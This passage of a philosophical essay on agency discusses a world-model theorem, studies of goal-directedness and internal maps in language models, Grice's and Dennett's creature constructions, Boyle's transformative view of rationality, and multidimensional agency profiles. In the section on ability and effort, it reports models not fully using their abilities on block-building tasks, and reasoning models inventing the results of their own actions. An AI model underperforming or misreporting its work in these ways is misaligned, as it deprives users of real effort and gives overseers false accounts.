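A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the transition probabilities. Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate obtained from the policy. They prove that for n greater than 1,

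|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time, and an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle chains of 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true probability. With chains of 10,001 sub-goals, it is within about 0.0075. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but with chains of 10,001 the estimate is still within about 0.022. The guarantee is poor for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate from an agent with δ = 0.1 and chains of 101 sub-goals could be off by nearly five times the probability itself.

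The proof infers transition probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, a button might open a door with an unknown probability p. The agent has to press it ten times, and can succeed by committing either to the door opening at most r times or to it opening more than r times. If p is 0.7 and r is 6, the first option succeeds 35% of the time and the second 65%. If r is 7, the figures are 62% and 38%. The best agent therefore switches from the second option to the first when r goes from 6 to 7, and an observer can infer that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the agent has to press the button a hundred times and switches between 69 and 70, p must lie between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for other actions and states gives the whole transition function. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

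The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open a door at the next step, an agent needs to know only that the button is more likely to work than the handle, not whether the button works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always makes the best choice.

The paper also tests a simplified version of its procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer chains. This is encouraging, though a software project has far more than 20 states.

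The word "contain" overstates what the theorem establishes. The theorem applies to any policy that is good enough, however it is produced, including a lookup table. If a table had entries for all these goals, an observer could work out p by looking up the same choices, even though the table doesn't use p to choose actions. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows.

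Still, the theorem implies that a system trained by a model-free method must contain the information in a model if it becomes general enough, even if engineers never built a model into it. A rat with two stored numbers doesn't need this information because it isn't general in this sense. Those numbers become useless if its goal changes from food to water.

Richens and colleagues considered only environments that the agent can see completely. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to hidden states and randomness, which matter for almost any real task. A coding agent, for example, doesn't see all of a large program at once, and its outputs usually involve some chance.

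### Ability and effort

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. MEG doesn't distinguish these, since it measures how strongly behaviour favours a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them, although Everitt had helped to develop MEG. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

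GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

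To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. In one test it only had to find the height of a single block. In another it had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, which also requires good estimates of height. Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of how tall that tower would be if it were built with the errors from the first test. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

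They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for three of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead without doing so.

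When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves, so the longer text of a larger task doesn't explain most of their shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

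The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them, though it may not be effort. A model might take too few measurements because it has trouble keeping track of several jobs, a weakness that the separate tests would have missed. The method also assumes that models do their best on the short tests, so a model that was equally careless everywhere would get a perfect score. Developers often train models to answer briefly, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

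These models are also more than a year old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering, because they tended to invent the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a coding agent of 2026, but an engineer could apply the method to one. She could ask the agent to find every place where a program uses a certain function, and later give it a repair that depends on finding them all. If it finds all twelve uses when asked to list them but stops after three during the repair, it can search properly but did not do so for the repair.

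### Looking for a map inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a model's internal map of its surroundings so that they could tell a bad map from a bad goal. They studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved towards a goal through square grids containing walls. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model received the whole grid as text before each move.

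The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal in every run.

The model also sometimes picked up keys that had no use. On grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key from one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually bring progress in games. If so, its behaviour resembles that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for worthless food, because a past association influences the action even though it has no value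 in the present task. The effect is weaker than an overtrained rat's habit, since the model usually ignored the key on grids without a door.

Arghal and colleagues then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers what each square of the grid contained. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations scored 39% on grids where the first scored 76%.

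Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map, so they infer that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With only four possible moves, and sometimes more than one correct, some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Under most conditions, the real grid also predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, which would be unexpected if the probe had found the map the model was using.

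The researchers also looked for plans by training another probe to predict the next ten moves at once. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activations recorded before. It was better at predicting five moves in a row from the earlier activations, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so only about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low baseline because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. The activations therefore contained some information about later moves, but not enough to recover a detailed route. The accuracy of the probe for the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%, so the model may replace general information about the grid with information about its next move.

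A probe can show that information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. If the model uses an internal map, this ought to change its moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the map causes the model's behaviour. The world-model theorem doesn't establish planning for the same reason, since an observer can recover a model of the surroundings without knowing whether the system relies on it.

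### Long tasks

People often take the length of the tasks an AI system can complete as a sign of how agentic it is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this length as a time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes in about 50% of attempts. Levine reports that on a set of software tasks this horizon had risen from seconds to about sixteen hours by May 2026, and METR considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks.

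The time horizon measures success, which depends on both ability and effort. A very capable system that often stops early could have the same horizon as a less capable one that always tries its hardest. The horizon is also measured in human working time, so a system that has memorized a solution may finish in a minute a task that takes an engineer a day. Levine notes that the measure doesn't define a goal or a belief.

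Long horizons are indirect evidence, because it is hard to see how a system could complete varied day-long tasks without noticing and correcting mistakes. But they don't meet the conditions of the world-model theorem, which requires a minimum level of success at every goal in the set. An agent that succeeds at half of all tasks may fail completely at the other half.

### The chatbot and the coding agent

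If a user describes the two levers to a chatbot and says that the food is now worthless, it will very probably recommend B. This shows that it can compare outcomes described to it, but not that it chooses its own words for their effects. A better test would be to devalue something the chatbot itself tends to produce. Suppose it ends every answer with a summary, and the user mentions that a program deletes the last paragraph before she sees it. If the chatbot keeps writing summaries, they are probably a habit from training. Chai and Railton consider such models' ability to reason about hypothetical cases still relatively shallow.

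The coding agent is easier to test, because an engineer can devalue one of its outcomes during a run. For example, she can leave a note in the project saying that the customer has cancelled a feature, without telling the agent to stop working on it. If the agent reads the note and moves on to another part of the program, its work on the feature depended on the feature's value. If it keeps repairing the feature after reading the note, it may be acting out of habit, or it may have judged its original instructions more important than the note. The engineer can distinguish these two explanations by asking the agent beforehand which should take priority.

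Neither result would settle whether the coding agent is an agent. A driver who changes gear without thinking is still acting, so acting doesn't always require planning. A system's inner organisation does determine how we may explain its actions. We can say that the coding agent edits a file in order to make the tests pass only if its expectation about the tests and the value it places on passing them affect whether it makes the edit.

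## Whether rational agency contains simpler agency

A rat that stops pressing a lever for worthless food and a driver who turns back from a flooded road both act on what they expect. The driver can also say why she turned back and consider whether her reason was a good one. Ferrero distinguishes two accounts of how such abilities relate to simpler agency. On an additive account, the kinds of agency form a sequence in which each keeps the basic operations of the simpler ones, so the driver has the rat's agency with these abilities added. On a transformative account, the kinds are different species of one genus, and a new capacity changes the older ones, including those the driver and the rat seem to share.

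People usually take the additive account for granted, whether they define agency from human agency downward or from simple behaviour upward. They tend to assume that an animal has whatever is left when reflection is removed from human agency, or that adding reflection to an animal's agency leaves the rest unchanged.

### Building a creature one power at a time

Paul Grice proposed a way of building up to human psychology in "Method in Philosophical Psychology", an address published in 1975. He imagined designing a series of creatures, which he called pirots, with their survival in mind. *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*, a set of notes on the method, quotes his description of it. The theorist writes a psychological theory for one type of creature, compares it with the concepts we apply to similar real creatures, and goes "back to the drawing-board"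 where the theory is inadequate. Grice wanted one procedure for the whole range of creatures rather than a separate theory for each kind of animal, because he thought richer sets of psychological concepts apply to more complex creatures, with humans at the top so far.

The method lets a theorist justify words like "belief" and "desire". If a creature stays in one place and absorbs whatever food drifts past, we can explain how it feeds without either word. A creature whose food is scattered has to move, and it will do better if it can register where the food is and go there only when it needs some. Something like belief and something like desire are useful in a theory of this second creature. *Before meaning*, a chapter that retraces Grice's experiment with sea sponges and lizards, describes how more complex organisms develop more nuanced ways of representing their surroundings for survival.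 Grice also suggested that in the theory of a simple creature no psychological state could be about another, so the creature might want food but couldn't judge that it wanted food, while a later creature could do both.

Bratman used the method in "Valuing and the Will" (2000) to build up to self-governance. His first creature acts on whichever desire is strongest at the time. The next can reflect on its desires, which sometimes changes them. But it has limited time to think and must coordinate its actions over time, so Bratman gives its successor plans. A planner still faces temptation. For example, a man who decides to drink one glass of wine with dinner may prefer a second once he has finished the first, though he will regret it tomorrow. A later creature therefore tends to keep to a plan if it expects to regret abandoning it. Still later creatures care about which of their desires move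 them, and have policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

This sequence makes self-governance less mysterious, because each addition solves a problem that the previous creature had. It doesn't show that the addition was the only solution, since a man can also deal with temptation by asking his wife to lock up the wine. The notes on Grice quote a stronger kind of argument, which would show that almost any suitable process of learning, evolution or optimisation would inevitably produce the trait. Richens and colleagues give an argument of this kind for world models. They proved that any policy that succeeds at enough long goals must encode how its environment works. Bratman gives no such argument for policies about desires, so his series shows how a creature like us could be built but leaves open whether a successful creature has to be like us.

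### Dennett's four creatures

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett sorted creatures by how they find out what works. All depend on generating and testing possibilities, but the testing happens in different places.

A Darwinian creature inherits its responses. Mutation and recombination produce many designs, and the worse ones leave fewer descendants, so the species improves although no individual does. The bacterium's rule for when to tumble evolved this way, and a bacterium with a bad rule can't learn a better one.

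A Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also varies its own responses and repeats the ones that bring rewards. It can therefore learn within its lifetime to use a lever that its ancestors never met. The overtrained rat that goes on pressing for worthless food behaves as a Skinnerian creature. The drawback of learning this way is that the creature has to survive its mistakes. If each new thing it tries has a 5% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

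A Popperian creature tries out possible actions in an inner model before it performs one. Dennett named it after Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. The model must resemble the world closely enough to expose some of the bad options. Suppose 5% of the possible actions are deadly, and the model lets the creature avoid four out of five of those. The risk in each action it tries then falls from 5% to about 1%, and its chance of surviving twenty actions rises from about 36% to about 81%. The rat that switches levers as soon as the food loses its value also tries out actions internally, in a small way.

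A Gregorian creature also uses tools that other individuals made. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more capable. Dennett considered words the most important tools of this kind. A girl whose mother tells her that a berry is poisonous can avoid it without tasting it or even having a model of what poison does. She can also use words to ask whether she is approaching a problem in the right way, which comes close to the critical reflection that Ferrero includes in full-blooded agency.

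Dennett's types are nested, so every Gregorian creature is also Popperian, Skinnerian and Darwinian. People have inherited reflexes and trained habits, but nesting doesn't settle whether a habit is the same in a person as in a rat. A driver who finds that she has turned towards her old office can feel foolish and resolve to pay attention next time, whereas a rat's habit changes only when the rewards do. Additive theorists think the driver has a rat's habit together with some thoughts about it, while transformative theorists think she has a different kind of habit.

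### The transformative objection

Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises theories that first explain perception and desire without any connection to reasons, then add rational thought as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle thinks that reason shapes our perception and desire themselves. *The Intellectual Animal* (2019) quotes his claim that these capacities are "distinct in species" from those of nonrational animals, though the same in genus. Boyle's companion paper, *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012), connects this view with a tradition going back to Aristotle, on which rationality is not just an additional mental power.

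John McDowell had argued for a similar view of perception in *Mind and World* (1994). When a woman sees dark clouds and concludes that it will rain, what she sees is her reason. McDowell held that an experience can be a reason only if concepts already shape what it presents. A bare sensation, like a bump on the head, might cause her to believe that it will rain, but it couldn't justify the belief. He accepted that animals perceive things, but denied that human perception is animal perception with concepts applied afterwards.

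*Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’* (Hegarty, 2025) summarises transformative theories as holding that the concepts we use for non-rational animals can't completely explain human rational capacities. This is a claim about explanation, so it is compatible with people and dogs having similar eyes and similar causes of thirst. A brain scan that found the same circuit for thirst in both species wouldn't refute it.

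Boyle raises two difficulties for the additive view, and compares both to classic problems for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. One, which he calls the interaction problem, is that it isn't clear how a desire can affect reasoning in the right way if desire is independent of reason. If thirst is merely a push towards water, it might cause the thought "I'll have a drink", but so might a hypnotist, and causing a decision is different from giving someone a reason for it. In Davidson's example of this difference, a climber's own attitudes make his hands open, yet he doesn't let go intentionally. The additive theorist might reply that the woman notices the push and reasons about it, but she could know that an animal has an urge to drink without knowing whether drinking would be a good idea.

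The other difficulty, the unity problem, is explaining how the added part and the old part could form one agent. Boyle asks what entitles reason, if it oversees an animal's perceptions and desires, to think of that animal as "I" rather than "it". A rider may notice that her horse is thirsty and steer it to the river, but the horse is the one that is thirsty. The additive view seems to put every person in the rider's position. *The Intellectual Animal* also sets out problems for additive theories, modelled on Aquinas's objections to a view he associated with Plato, that a rational animal has one soul for sensing and another that makes it rational.

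In the 2012 manuscript, Boyle concluded that the interaction and unity problems give us reason to reject additive theories. In the version published in 2016, he is more cautious and argues only for a general scepticism about them. He also only sketches the transformative alternative, so a reader who accepts his criticism doesn't get a worked-out theory to replace the additive ones.

### How an additive theorist can reply

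The rat's expectation that lever A brings food is already about something, can be true or false, and favours pressing A when the rat wants food. Reflection could take up and assess a state like this without having to create its content, so the interaction problem looks less serious than it would if everything below reason were a blind push. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, defends the possibility of nonconceptual reasons for action. She grants, for the sake of argument, that only conceptual content can justify beliefs. It doesn't follow that reasons for action have to be conceptual too, and she thinks it seems to follow only if we have already put knowledge ahead of action. This blocks the step from McDowell's view of perception to a similar view of agency. It doesn't challenge his view of perception, though, and people act on beliefs they get by perceiving.

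An additive theorist can reply to the unity problem that the agent is the whole animal, not just the part of it that reflects. The animal has thirst and a capacity to reflect in the same way that it has lungs and legs, and "I" refers to all of it. This seems right, but it only explains why the thirst is in fact the agent's, whereas Boyle asks why she is entitled to think of it as hers. The additive theorist might add that a person can monitor only one animal's desires from the inside, so she never has to wonder whose they are.

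That answer treats desires as things a person discovers in herself, which suits some desires better than others. A woman can tell whether she is hungry by paying attention to how she feels, but she decides whether she wants to go to a concert by thinking about the programme and the price of the tickets. Her desire to go depends on reasons from the start, so the transformative account describes it better. The additive account does better with hunger, and better still with the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who might well see it as something separate from himself.

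*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk, argues that transformative theories confuse the epistemic and reflective dimensions of the rational use of perception. Roughly, a dog that sees a cat run up a tree may know where the cat is without being able to ask itself how good its evidence is. The talk then argues that if nonrational animals don't perceive in precisely our sense, they don't perceive at all, which is hard to believe of a dog chasing a cat.

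Boyle can answer that perceiving is a genus with more than one species, but then he has to say what its species have in common. If the dog and its owner both see the cat because both can pick it out, follow it and be wrong about where it went, an additive theorist will start from those shared abilities. Boyle can still deny that they are a component of human perception, because a definition that covers two things doesn't show that one contains the other. Bicycles and ships are both vehicles, and we can say what a vehicle is, but nobody makes a ship by adding parts to a plain vehicle.

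Experiments bear on the dispute only indirectly. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because arrowheads point outwards on one and inwards on the other. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so part of her vision works independently of what she knows. McDowell could accept this, because the viewer can still refuse to believe that the lines are unequal, and reason can affect what sort of thing an experience is without controlling how things look.

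Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson reported in 1995 on chimpanzees that had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another animal got the dish the chimpanzee pointed to, and the chimpanzee got the other. One chimpanzee, Sheba, kept pointing to the larger amount. She had learned numerals, and when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, she began pointing to the smaller number. When they brought back the sweets, she went back to pointing to the larger amount. The numerals helped her avoid acting on her impulse to point to the larger amount but didn't change that impulse, which is what an additive account would predict. However, learning a few numerals doesn't make Sheba a rational animal in Boyle's sense, so he needn't expect it to transform her desires.

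According to Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle's later *Transparency and Reflection* treats "non-positional" self-awareness as essential to the human mind, but the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. The term "non-positional" comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who gives the example of a man counting cigarettes. The man is thinking about the cigarettes and not about himself, but if asked what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting. Roessler questions whether this additive account of reflection fits the rest of Boyle's view. If it does, the same mind can contain both relations, and it would be a mistake to look for a single answer that covers hunger, habit, sight and the desire to go to a concert.

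### What the objection would change

Creature construction can accommodate part of the objection. Grice defined psychological concepts by their roles in psychological laws. For a simple creature, one law might be that it moves forward if it wants food and believes there is food ahead. This isn't true of a planner, who may be hungry, see a bakery and walk past it because she has a train to catch. Her desire has a different role from the simple creature's, so by Grice's standard, adding planning has changed what a desire is. But the theorist worked out the new role from the old one and the new capacity, without starting from reason.

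A theorist who constructs rational agency from simpler agency can therefore agree with Boyle that the later creature's desires are different, and still think that the earlier creature helps to explain them. The main question is whether such an explanation can be complete. The doubtful step in Bratman's series is the one where a creature starts to treat a desire as a reason. The construction succeeds if the creature only has to give the desire some weight in its planning. But if it must also understand what a reason is, the theorist seems to have assumed the capacity for reason that the construction was supposed to explain.

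If the objection is right, removing reflection from a woman's agency, as the subtractive route does, wouldn't produce a dog's agency. It would leave a description of desires that respond to reasons in a creature that can't consider reasons, and that description might fit nothing. A philosopher then couldn't assume that Davidson's account of belief and desire, with a few clauses removed, applies to O'Brien's cat. She could still cite the cat as evidence that acting doesn't require reflection, but she wouldn't have learned much about what the cat has in place of a woman's desires.

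The objection also matters for people who have lost some of their powers or never developed them. Ferrero asks how we should understand human agency that lacks the standard combination of powers. Consider a man with advanced dementia who can no longer explain why he refuses to wear a certain coat. On an additive account, he may have lost only the upper layers of his agency and kept the simpler agency beneath them. On a transformative account, he has partly impaired human agency and never had an animal's agency underneath, so his refusal may owe a good deal to reasons he once had. A carer who holds the transformative view has more reason to ask his family about the coat.

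The bottom-up approach can keep its definitions, because if the biological account of the bacterium is correct, no fact about human reason makes it false. But an account of people may not be able to build on that account without changing it. A cell that doesn't take in sugar is failing by its own standard, whereas a woman who fasts for religious reasons feels hunger but doesn't count going without food as a failure. Someone who explains her conduct by adding beliefs to a need for food therefore has to revise what the need does as well. A bottom-up theorist can make such revisions at every level, and has to give up only the hope that the explanation of one level will carry over unchanged to the next.

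### Language models and the order of the levels

Grice and Dennett both place language after needs, perception and learning. A chatbot can give reasons in fluent English, but it has no hunger and sees nothing unless developers connect it to images or a camera. In Dennett's series, it has the words of a Gregorian creature, but it is much less clear that it has what the lower levels provide. Training by reward resembles Skinnerian learning, but most of a model's training consists of predicting sentences that people wrote, not trying things and learning from the results. As for Popperian testing, Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map from a language model but couldn't establish that the model used it.

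Some behaviour also suggests that each level can occur without the other. In Everitt and colleagues' block-building experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro remarked that it should measure more, but this had no visible effect on what it did. Many animals, by contrast, check more carefully when more depends on the result but can't say why. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, however, and a 2026 coding agent that reruns its tests after each change does adjust to consequences. Its developers combined the capacities in an unusual order, starting with language and then adding tools, memory and a loop through which its actions have effects.

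Boyle wrote his critique before there were AI systems that reason without perceiving or wanting anything, but both of the views he discusses apply to them. An additive theorist treats rational thought as independent of perception and desire, so she has no obvious reason to deny that such a system could think rationally. But she also describes rational thought as monitoring and regulating perception and desire, and in such a system it would have nothing to regulate. On the transformative view, human reason is a way of perceiving and wanting as much as a way of thinking. A system that neither perceives nor wants couldn't have that kind of reason, however good its arguments were, and could at most have a different kind of reason from ours.

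The order of the levels may still hold for language as a whole, even if it doesn't hold for each system that uses language. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute the purposeful structure of a model's output to the people who wrote its training texts. Those people had bodies, needs and habits, so the lower levels came first in the writers, though not in the model. A defender of the order could add that the model only repeats the writers' reasons and has none of its own.

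An engineer can test part of that claim in a coding agent by removing the reason the agent gives for its behaviour, much as she would devalue an outcome to check whether a behaviour is a habit. If the agent says it is leaving an old file alone because a customer still uses it, she can tell it that the customer has switched to something else and see whether it now removes the file. An agent that passed many such tests would be acting on reasons it can state, without ever having been hungry or hurt, and Dennett's series does not include a creature of that kind.

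## Agency as a profile, and what each definition is for

A bacterium feeds itself but does not plan, whereas a coding agent can follow a plan for hours and has no body to feed. Saying which has more agency would leave out most of what is interesting about them. Several authors instead describe a system by its level on several separate capacities, which together make up its agency profile.

### Dung's five dimensions

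Dung uses five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it keeps seeking certain states despite disturbances, and if ascribing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control it. Every living thing meets this definition, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because we learn nothing more about it by saying it wants to get its sums right. The high level of goal-directedness requires goal-directed control, as opposed to habit.

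A minimally autonomous system can start acting by itself. A cat can do this, but somebody has to switch on a television or prompt ChatGPT. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, so it can acquire goals that its designer didn't intend.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has none if it only supplies information to a human, who then acts. It has low efficacy if it acts under human supervision or only in a virtual world, and high efficacy if it acts successfully on the physical world unaided. Dung accepts that a woman with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, lacks efficacy, though she is an agent and scores high on everything else.

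Minimal planning requires a system to have learned that some results are worth having because of what they make possible later. Dung's examples include scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. The further ahead a system can plan coherently, the higher it scores.

Finally, intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung says less about its minimal level. Having beliefs seems to belong to the lower part of the scale, and the highest level is being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

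Dung scores chess programs and language models on some of these dimensions but doesn't discuss coding agents. An asterisk in the table marks a score that comes from applying his definitions rather than from Dung himself.

| Dimension | Chess engine | Chatbot answering one prompt | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal; high in its search* | Minimal | High, if its work isn't mere habit* |
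| Autonomy | Minimal* | None | Minimal* |
| Efficacy | Low* | None | Low* |
| Planning | Minimal or higher* | Very limited | Fairly high* |
| Intentionality | None* | Unclear* | Unclear* |

The autonomy scores are the most doubtful. Dung counts game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning as minimally autonomous, and he mentions video games, where the system keeps acting without a prompt. AlphaZero waits for its opponent's move much as a chatbot waits for a question, although it needed no outside opponent when it trained against itself. The coding agent also waits for a task, but then takes hundreds of steps before it needs another prompt. How long a system can act between prompts looks like a better measure of autonomy than whether it needs prompts at all.

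The scale also ranks acting unprompted below learning, so learning doesn't count unless the system can also act unprompted. A chatbot that can't do so scores zero, even if it has learned nearly everything it can do. A thermostat has learned nothing, but it switches itself on and heats a real room without help, so it seems to have minimal autonomy and high efficacy, and scores higher than the chatbot on both. This is odd but acceptable, since the thermostat does do more by itself. It would be harder to accept if the scores were added into a total.

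Dung compares systems on each dimension separately rather than adding up their scores. By his rule, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent probably has more agency than the chatbot, but it can't be compared with the bacterium, which has higher efficacy and no planning. If each dimension had three levels (none, minimal and high), and a system with no goals scored "none" on all of them, there would be 163 possible profiles, and the rule would rank only about 29% of the pairs.

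Ranking the rest requires weighting the dimensions against each other, and there is no agreed way to do that for agency. Suppose that "none" is worth 0, "minimal" or "low" 1 and "high" 2. The bacterium gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4, and the coding agent, if we count its intentionality as 0, gets 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6. But if efficacy counts four times as much as each of the other dimensions, the bacterium scores higher, by 10 to 9.

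### Other lists

Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), avoid defining agency and instead list four characteristics that tend to increase it. These are goal-directedness, long-term planning, directness of impact, which is close to Dung's efficacy, and underspecification, which means that a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how. The list doesn't include beliefs or reflection.

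Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They don't require humanlike mental states, since a robot may find its way around a room without having humanlike beliefs about it. Their autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the person in charge must be ready to take over at any time, and at level 5 the system does everything without oversight. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal pursued directly to goals with many sub-goals that the system has to balance and put in order.

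For efficacy they combine how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A system that only observes scores 0. For the others, their table of scores amounts to

E = i + e − 1

where i is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and e is 1, 2 or 3 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. "Mediated" means that the system affects the real world only through people. Complete control of a simulated world therefore scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, the same as a slight effect on a physical one. A chatbot whose users act on its advice scores at least 2, whereas Dung gives it nothing.

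The coding agent doesn't fit any of these environments. It deletes real files without anyone else having to act, but it doesn't handle tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own example of a system that trades millions of dollars by itself raises the same problem. They present the scores as a first guide that may need adjusting, and it would be sensible to add a fourth kind of environment for software with real consequences. They are right that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

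Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They add others for more sophisticated agents, such as self-reflection, communication and self-regulation by norms. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, surveys several disciplines and arrives at eight dimensions. Autonomy, goal-directedness and learning are on both lists. Crook's other five are flexibility, embodiment, reflexivity (reflecting on one's goals and reasons), structural coherence (having parts that work together) and temporal coherence (coordinating earlier and later actions).

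*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects tests for five dimensions of agency: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. In one navigation test, a robot scores zero if it doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. A robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5. Like METR's time horizon, this score doesn't separate ability from effort.

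Goals are the only item on all six lists, and they come from the bottom-up route. Dung's intentionality and Crook's reflexivity come from the philosophy of human action. Planning comes from both routes, because Bratman began with people's plans, while Dung's minimal level applies to systems trained by reward. Efficacy and underspecification don't really come from either route. They reflect an engineer's or regulator's interest in how much people have left to the machine.

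Even "autonomy" means different things in different lists. Suppose an engineer who has been approving each of the coding agent's commands stops doing so. The agent's autonomy rises on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which measures oversight, but stays the same on Dung's definition, because the agent could have continued by itself all along.

### What holds the dimensions together

If agency is one thing, there should be a reason why these dimensions belong to it and others don't. Dung's reason is that each of the other four describes how a system pursues its goals: whether it acts without prompting, affects the world, keeps to its goals over a long time or holds them for reasons. But speed, in a chess engine for example, also describes how a system pursues its goals, and nobody lists it as a dimension of agency. To exclude speed, Dung has to appeal to how people already use the word "agency"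 and to how useful the resulting account is.

Chai and Railton have a better answer. They call their seven capacities a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities work together to make certain tasks possible. A system that has goals and represents its options can form expectations about which option is worth most, choose on that basis, and learn when the result isn't what it expected. Without goals, the expected values would have nothing to measure. This explains why the capacities go together and why speed isn't one of them. It also suggests that efficacy, unlike the mechanism that chooses actions, depends partly on a system's situation, as with the woman with locked-in syndrome, who hasn't lost any part of that mechanism.

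Describing agency as a profile still leaves open what counts as an agent at all. Dung requires minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moves entirely at random may start by itself and knock over furniture, but it isn't an agent, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require both goals and the ability to influence the environment. A program that pursues a goal but can't affect anything might therefore count as an agent without efficacy under Dung's definition, but not as an agent under theirs.

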